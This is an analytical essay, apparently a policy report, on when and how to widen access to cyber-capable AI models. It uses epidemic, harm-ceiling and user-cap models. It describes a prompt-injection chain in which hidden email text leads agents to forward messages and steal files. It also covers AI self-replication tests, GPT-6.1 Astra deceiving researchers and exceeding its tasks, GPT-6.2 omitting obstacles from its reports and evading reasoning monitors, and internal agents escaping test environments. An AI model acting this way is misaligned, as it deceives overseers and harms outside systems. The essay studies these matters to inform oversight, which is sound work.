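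Unlike a lockdown, which binds everyone in the country, a developer's restriction binds only its own customers. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. This weakens the claim that restricting Mythos kept the whole capability out of reach. It does not prove that those models would have found the flaws first, since anyone reproducing a published result has some idea where to look.

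China could keep its restrictions for years because it controlled its borders. A single AI developer can't control what others release. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months, and AISI later estimated a somewhat shorter gap. If a protection takes two years to build, one developer therefore has little reason to hold back a model until it is ready, because open-weight models will probably have matched that model by then.

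### Who pays for the restriction

In a lockdown, almost everyone gives up work, schooling or company, so pressure to end it builds quickly. When a developer withholds a model, the losses fall on people who would have used it and on those they would have helped, many of whom do not know what they are missing. Withholding a model for a month usually does far less total harm than a month of lockdown, which supports a longer restriction. But there is also less public pressure to end a restriction that has stopped being useful.

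The people who bear this burden may also be the ones left in danger. People who depend on a hospital or power grid have no say in who gets Mythos Preview first, but they suffer if Anthropic overlooks a flaw in those systems. Schneier and Lie argue that a company with limited staff and expertise is bound to overlook some flaws. They expect that, without expert help, the model will be weakest on unusual software, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the missing expertise, while defenders with the same knowledge have no access to the model.

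Schneier and Lie want independent audits and funded access for academics and specialists. This would reduce the downsides of a restriction without opening the model to everyone. But each new group of partners adds people who could leak access, so the developer should choose partners based on which systems they can protect.

### Where epidemic reasoning does apply

Some software does spread like an infection. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many operators had not installed it. No authority could have organised a response in ten minutes, so the advice to act before growth is visible applies in full to software like this.

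A worm's reproduction number is the average number of machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it. If that number is 1.2, patching just over a sixth of the vulnerable machines in advance is enough to stop growth. Without advance patching, the standard model predicts that the worm will reach about 31% of vulnerable machines and die out if operators clean and patch each infected machine. If they only clean the machines, the worm persists, with about a sixth of vulnerable machines infected at any time.

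An AI system that copied itself could be harder to stop than an ordinary computer worm, because it might look for a different flaw on each machine. But a large model needs expensive processors to run, and few hacked computers have them. A small program that sends its requests to a hosted model would spread more easily, though the model's provider could disable every copy by cutting off access.

AISI has tested the abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help. In its December 2025 review, it reported that success rates in these controlled tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where providers check customers' identities and security staff can intervene.

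A reproduction number depends on how many attempts each copy makes, as well as on these success rates. If each copy could make two attempts to create another before someone shut it down, a 60% chance of success per attempt would give a reproduction number of 1.2, and a 5% chance would give 0.1. But if copying required four separate tasks, each with a 60% chance of success, a full attempt would succeed only 13% of the time. The reproduction number would then be about 0.26, and each copy would need at least eight attempts to raise it above one. Better estimates would require testing the complete process against defenders who are trying to stop it.

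Harm can also spread between agents when one agent's output becomes another's instructions. For example, an email may contain hidden text telling an agent to forward the message and steal a file. If each agent that obeys can forward the message to only nine others, and a tenth of them obey, the reproduction number is 0.9 and the chain dies out. If the developer raises the limit to twelve, the reproduction number becomes 1.2 and the chain can grow. A small change in permissions can therefore let an attack spread, even if the model and its users stay the same. Agents can also draw one another into an attack, as hundreds appear to have done in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Developers should loosen limits on contact between agents in small steps, and be able to cut off that contact quickly.

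The comparison also holds when capacity to respond is limited, even if the harm doesn't spread from one victim to another. Suppose response teams can handle 100 incidents a month. If 1,200 incidents arrive evenly over a year, the teams keep up. If the same 1,200 arrive within three months, 900 are still waiting at the end, and the last victims wait another nine months for help. Spreading the incidents out therefore prevents harm even if their total stays the same. A delay followed by full release would only postpone the queue, so the developer has to open access gradually.

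Patching creates a similar queue. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that AI may report flaws faster than developers can test the repairs, and that a rushed patch can itself cause failures. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. When maintainers are already behind, even a release to trusted defenders can add to the backlog if those defenders find flaws without helping to fix them.

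## Rules for lifting restrictions, tested on actual releases

A developer that has restricted the flaw-finding model needs a rule for admitting the next group of users. It can set a date, require a test result, keep estimated harm below a set limit, or cap the number of users and raise the cap as evidence comes in.

| Rule | What the developer has to measure | If harm jumps | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
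| Fixed date | Nothing on the day, though choosing the date takes an estimate of how fast defenders work | Access opens on schedule | Postponing is easy, but defenders may then take later dates less seriously |
| Required test | The model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards | A new model can land far above the limit when the last one was far below it | The developer can close hosted access if a later test fails |
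| Ceiling on estimated risk | Attempts, chance of success and damage for each kind of attack | The estimate stays too low until someone updates it | The developer can cut hosted access when the estimate rises |
| Cap on exposure | Number of users, worst plausible harm rate, and time needed to detect and stop harm | The loss stays tolerable only if the assumed worst rate was high enough | The cap works only if the developer can close access |

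A fixed date suits a defender-first window, such as the 24 weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* calculates, because software makers can plan their repairs around it. But the developer chooses the date before it knows how the repairs will go. Attackers get access to the model on that date even if a third of hospitals still lack the patch. The developer can keep most of the benefit of a deadline by opening access on the date unless the model fails a test named in advance. Publishing any failed result would make it harder to keep extending the restriction out of habit.

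### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must delay release, or even development, until it has safeguards Y in place. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may deploy it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

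People who expect this capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can agree on such a commitment, because it requires little more than testing until a model comes close to having the capability.

The main difficulty is telling when a model is close to a dangerous capability. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices with and without the model try to build a real weapon. Karnofsky lists easier approximations, from laboratory work with a harmless substitute to written questions. In one design, a human expert plays a future model over chat to show which steps benefit most from advice. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was a laboratory experiment.

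The cheapest tests are usually much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but one that does well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Developers have therefore applied safeguards when they could not rule out the danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" level for biology, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. The trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of about that date, so these safeguards may have come before anyone needed them.

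Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer. To give warning of a jump, the buffer must be larger than the biggest advance between one test and the next. On AISI's 32-step network attack, a rule requiring safeguards once a model completed half the steps on average would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the rule had required a completed attack, it would have applied only in April, when Mythos Preview could already finish the attack.

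### What developers' own frameworks leave open

Most large developers have published commitments of roughly this form. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only eight policies have both thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, since Magic's has only the thresholds and Naver's has only the conditions.

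OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. An internal safety group recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The framework therefore lets OpenAI set the standard for releasing its own models.

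Two models from April 2026 show how much these policies differ. When OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.5 at the High level for cyber capability, it added safeguards, launched a trusted-access programme and published its results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at least as capable, but no formal rule applied to it. Anthropic had said in an earlier policy that the right cyber threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in its February 2026 policy. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common threshold would have required both companies to act at once.

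But Anthropic, which had no threshold, imposed the stricter limit by keeping its model from the public. The lack of a threshold left outsiders with no stated condition to check the decision against and no way to predict when the restriction would end.

A published threshold holds only as long as the developer is willing to keep it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after the model that became GPT-6 Astra came near the Critical level. The revision came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs, so it was not simply a loosening. But California's frontier AI law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard, so a developer can still rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient.

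*The Oracle's Gambit* also objects that such frameworks settle whether to release a model but not when or in what order. An if-then commitment can stop a release until the safeguards are ready, but it gives no reason to admit ten thousand users before ten million after that.

### A shared minimum test

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes AISI's 32-step attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run and a number of runs fixed in advance. Testers have to fix the token budget because performance rises with it. Anterola and colleagues cite one study in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

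They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the exact method they choose, one successful run is enough to meet this requirement, so it adds nothing. The number of runs matters far more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, and a 5% chance of failing all sixty. At AISI's estimate of $85 per run for Opus 4.6, sixty runs would cost about $5,100, which is very little for a developer of such models.

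The proposal includes higher levels for finding unknown flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems. Anterola and colleagues consider the flaw-finding level already passed for open-source software, because one system of AI agents has found 203 previously unknown flaws in it. The lowest level takes effect only when the capability exists, like an if-then commitment without a buffer. A developer could add a warning level, based on the average number of steps, without changing the test.

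### A ceiling on estimated harm

A test result doesn't say how much harm a release would do. Anterola and colleagues estimate that separately, as

extra yearly harm = s · Σ (N₁ · P₁ · h₁ − N₀ · P₀ · h₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from a success. The subscript 1 marks values with AI and 0 marks values without it. The sum runs over different kinds of attack. Exposure relative to public API access is s, so s is 1 for public API access. Vetting lowers s by excluding dangerous users, so s can fall by much more than the number of users does.

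For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay under $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The next table varies their assumptions. Its last two rows use the two ends of their range for the present cost of cybercrime.

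| Assumption | Extra yearly harm with public access | Highest exposure under a $1 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Their central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Better defences cancel all the extra low-skill crime | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

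Public access exceeds the ceiling in every row. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs, including how well each form of access limits exposure, so this result supports the method less than it might seem to. They present the percentages as targets for auditors, who would have to measure how often false identities get through vetting and how often jailbreaks succeed.

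The choice of ceiling is also questionable. California's $1 billion figure refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of attacks, and about 73% of that total comes from phishing and other common crime. A developer that used this ceiling would restrict its model mainly because of many small thefts. It would do better to set separate limits for routine losses and catastrophes, and to weigh the routine losses against the benefits of use, which the estimate leaves out.

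If harm jumps, the ceiling limits it only to the extent that someone has updated the inputs. The completion rate on AISI's network doubled between two versions of Mythos Preview, from 3 to 6 runs in ten. Doubling P₁ at least doubles the extra harm from that kind of attack, so a developer still using the old figure would permit at least twice the exposure it intended. Gan's limit on monthly risk during development also depends on current estimates.

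Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to calculate any figure, so a ceiling on estimated risk is hardest to use for the kind of harm that most needs one.

### How many users a stage can hold

A cap on exposure requires less knowledge. The developer does not have to predict the harm rate, only to choose one that it is unlikely to exceed. Suppose a stage has N users, each causing harm at a rate r per week in the worst plausible case. If the developer needs τ weeks to detect the harm and stop it, the loss before access closes is N · r · τ. To keep that within a tolerated loss L, the stage must satisfy

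N ≤ L / (r · τ)

With a tolerated loss of 10 (in millions of dollars, for example), a rate of 0.0005 per user per week and a lag of four weeks, the stage may have up to 10 / (0.0005 × 4) = 5,000 users.

| Time to detect and stop harm | Users, if the worst rate is 0.0005 a week | Users, if it is 0.005 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 140,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 week | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 weeks | 5,000 | 500 |
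| 12 weeks | 1,667 | 167 |

Faster detection increases the number of people a stage can admit as much as a safer model does. A developer that cuts the lag from four weeks to one can admit four times as many people without changing the model. The lag lasts until access has closed, so it includes the time staff take to investigate a report and agree on a response.

The developer must also hold the stage at its limit for at least as long as the lag. If it admits 5,000 users and doubles the number after two weeks, a harm that began on the first day reaches 15 by the end of the fourth week, instead of the 10 it would have reached with 5,000 users throughout.

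The cap can rise as evidence arrives, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. Suppose each incident does 1 unit of harm, and 5,000 users cause no visible incident in eight weeks. Only the first four weeks count, because harm from the last four may still be hidden. That leaves 20,000 user-weeks. By the usual bound for a record without incidents, the rate is unlikely to exceed 3/20,000, or 0.00015 incidents per user-week. The next stage may then include about 16,700 users. This step is valid only if the new users resemble the old ones. If the developer admits people its vetting had excluded, or switches on a new function, it should go back to the cautious rate.

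L also limits the expected loss, not the actual loss. If the harm would come as a single disaster with a loss of 1,000, an expected loss of 10 means a 1% chance of that disaster. A developer that cannot accept that chance needs a much lower L.

### Where the stage limit fails

If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot stop the harm, so τ equals the time the copies stay useful. If that is three years, the formula allows 128 users, but the developer cannot limit a public file to 128 people. We can therefore conclude from the limit only that the developer needs its evidence before publication.

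A short period of hosted access rarely supplies that evidence. Commey records that Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. If harm takes four weeks to notice, eleven days of use can reveal very little of it. Before an irreversible release, it is more useful to fine-tune the model as a hostile user might and evaluate the result, as OpenAI did in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss.

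The limit also fails for hosted models if harm continues after access ends. Suppose each user leaves behind an average of c in later harm, from flaws found or attack programs written while the service was open. The condition becomes

N ≤ L / (r · τ + c)

If c is 0.01, the stage in the example shrinks from 5,000 users to 833. Even instant detection would raise that only to 1,000, because closing access doesn't reduce c.

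Some lasting harm does not depend on the number of users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can train another model on a hosted model's answers, which passes on its abilities without its safeguards. One customer may be enough to do this. If such a copy would cause harm of 50, even the smallest release stage cannot guarantee a loss below 10, and the expected loss stays within 10 only if the chance of a copy is at most 20%.

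Someone copying a model can make a better copy by extracting the hidden reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI tested attacks that try to extract this reasoning, and their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. The 0.2% is not the chance of a successful copy, because a copier can also learn from the answers that every customer sees.

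### Conditions that developers actually set

Actual restrictions have ended for less exact reasons than these rules would give.

| Model | Stated condition for wider access | Length of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Evidence about misuse of the smaller versions | 264 days |
| Mythos Preview | Time for software makers to prepare, then strong safeguards on a public model | About two months until Fable 5 |
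| Fable 5, while suspended | Compliance with a US export-control order | 19 days |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | Safeguards to match a Critical rating, and vetting of users | From September 2026, and still in force for the public in November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Better conduct on scope, authorisation and reporting | Never released, with a successor after nearly two months |

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published two larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had not set release dates or required test results in advance. OpenAI could learn from each release but could not undo it.

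There are at least two explanations for why little harm was recorded. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Two graduate students published their own version of the largest model in August, so in its last months the restriction held back few people who really wanted the model. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a similar model released all at once in the same year.

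### Mythos Preview and the return of Fable 5

The best evidence that early access protects anyone comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. Anthropic's count of 10,000 flaws across all partners is not a count of fixed flaws.

The number doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. Attackers might never have found or been able to use some of the 271 flaws, and Mozilla's engineers might have found others using older tools with the same effort. Firefox also updates itself on most computers, but hospital equipment seldom updates itself, so the result may not carry over to the systems that most need protection.

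Anthropic could have learned more by choosing some of its partners at random. If more maintainers apply than a programme can admit, the developer can draw lots among similar projects. It can then compare how many flaws the admitted and waiting groups repair, and how many of the unrepaired flaws attackers exploit. The waiting group is no worse off than it would be on an ordinary waiting list.

Anthropic said it aimed to give the industry time to prepare, but it did not define when the industry would be ready. A government body may eventually be able to measure readiness. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July 2026 to check flaws found by AI and pass them to the defenders responsible. The announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired flaws. With such figures, a developer could make release depend on the share of serious flaws that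 operators of important systems have patched.

Fable 5 reached the public about two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, much sooner than the 24 weeks in the model of early access. The comparison is loose because Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and the less restricted Mythos 5 stayed with trusted partners. The release therefore tested the safeguards more than the value of waiting.

The suspension on 12 June came from outside Anthropic's own process, but it was close to an experiment because a widely used model was unavailable everywhere for 19 days. If people were using Fable 5 for many attacks, the number of new attacks should have fallen during the suspension and risen again afterwards. But attackers could switch to other models, and victims often notice an attack weeks later, so only a large, fast effect would be visible.

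### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of an if-then commitment in use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI began the release two days later with the advanced cyber functions restricted. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of jailbreaks, obedience to restrictions and unintended communication between agents, as well as outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research.

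In November OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, so approved defenders got it about two months after the public got the general model. During that time OpenAI learned that its protections could weaken from one model to the next, when GPT-6.2 proved easier to jailbreak.

Nobody can tell from the release alone whether the restriction reduced attacks. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, the month the model came out. That timing doesn't show whether the release contributed to the rise, or whether attacks would have risen further without the safeguards.

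GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that failed its condition. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work (quoted in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

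Here a test stopped a release that the company wanted, which is evidence against the view that such commitments are only for show. It is much less clear what the successor had to achieve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day and quoted by thezvi, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

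Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the behaviour that stopped the shelved model's release. On one aspect of honest reporting, it was worse than the model already on sale. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept that, but without a pass mark published in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model met the original standard or OpenAI changed the standard. thezvi adds that similar scores may mean the newer model is worse, because tests are likely to become more misleading over time.

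OpenAI then released the general model widely. *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, an article on the Russian technology site the-geek.ru, reports that customers on several paid plans and API users could use it from the first day. OpenAI based the release on a required test and did not cap exposure afterward. Suppose a million people used the model and the worst plausible rate was 0.0005, as in the earlier example. To keep the loss within 10, OpenAI would have to detect and stop harm in about three hours. If that took four weeks, its safeguards would have to reduce the rate by a factor of 200.

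### Harm before any public release

All these rules apply only once outsiders get access, which can be too late. OpenAI linked the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its internal cyber tests, which it had run with reduced safeguards. Commey reports that OpenAI later investigated and found that an internal research model was the main cause. The public had no access to that model, so a cap based only on the number of customers would have counted no exposure.

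The incident shows that internal use can harm outsiders. Commey cautions that it does not show that ordinary hosted access is dangerous, or that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two signs of growing risk: the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.

OpenAI has since extended its rules to cover models still in the laboratory. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the test systems. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

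The stage limit applies to internal agents too, if the developer counts agents and hours instead of customers and weeks. Suppose the tolerated loss is again 10, and each agent in a risky test could cause harm of 0.01 an hour. The developer may then run 33 agents at once if staff need 30 hours to notice and stop a problem, or 1,000 if they need one hour.

OpenAI's monitoring may have produced a reduction of this size. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July activity through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so the replay probably overstates how well the system would detect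 something new.

An incident in September is better evidence, because it was live. A model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is only one success, and any escape the monitors missed would not appear in the record. OpenAI could estimate how many escapes the monitors miss by having a separate team stage some without warning the people on duty. It could then use the slowest response, not the average, to decide how many agents to run.
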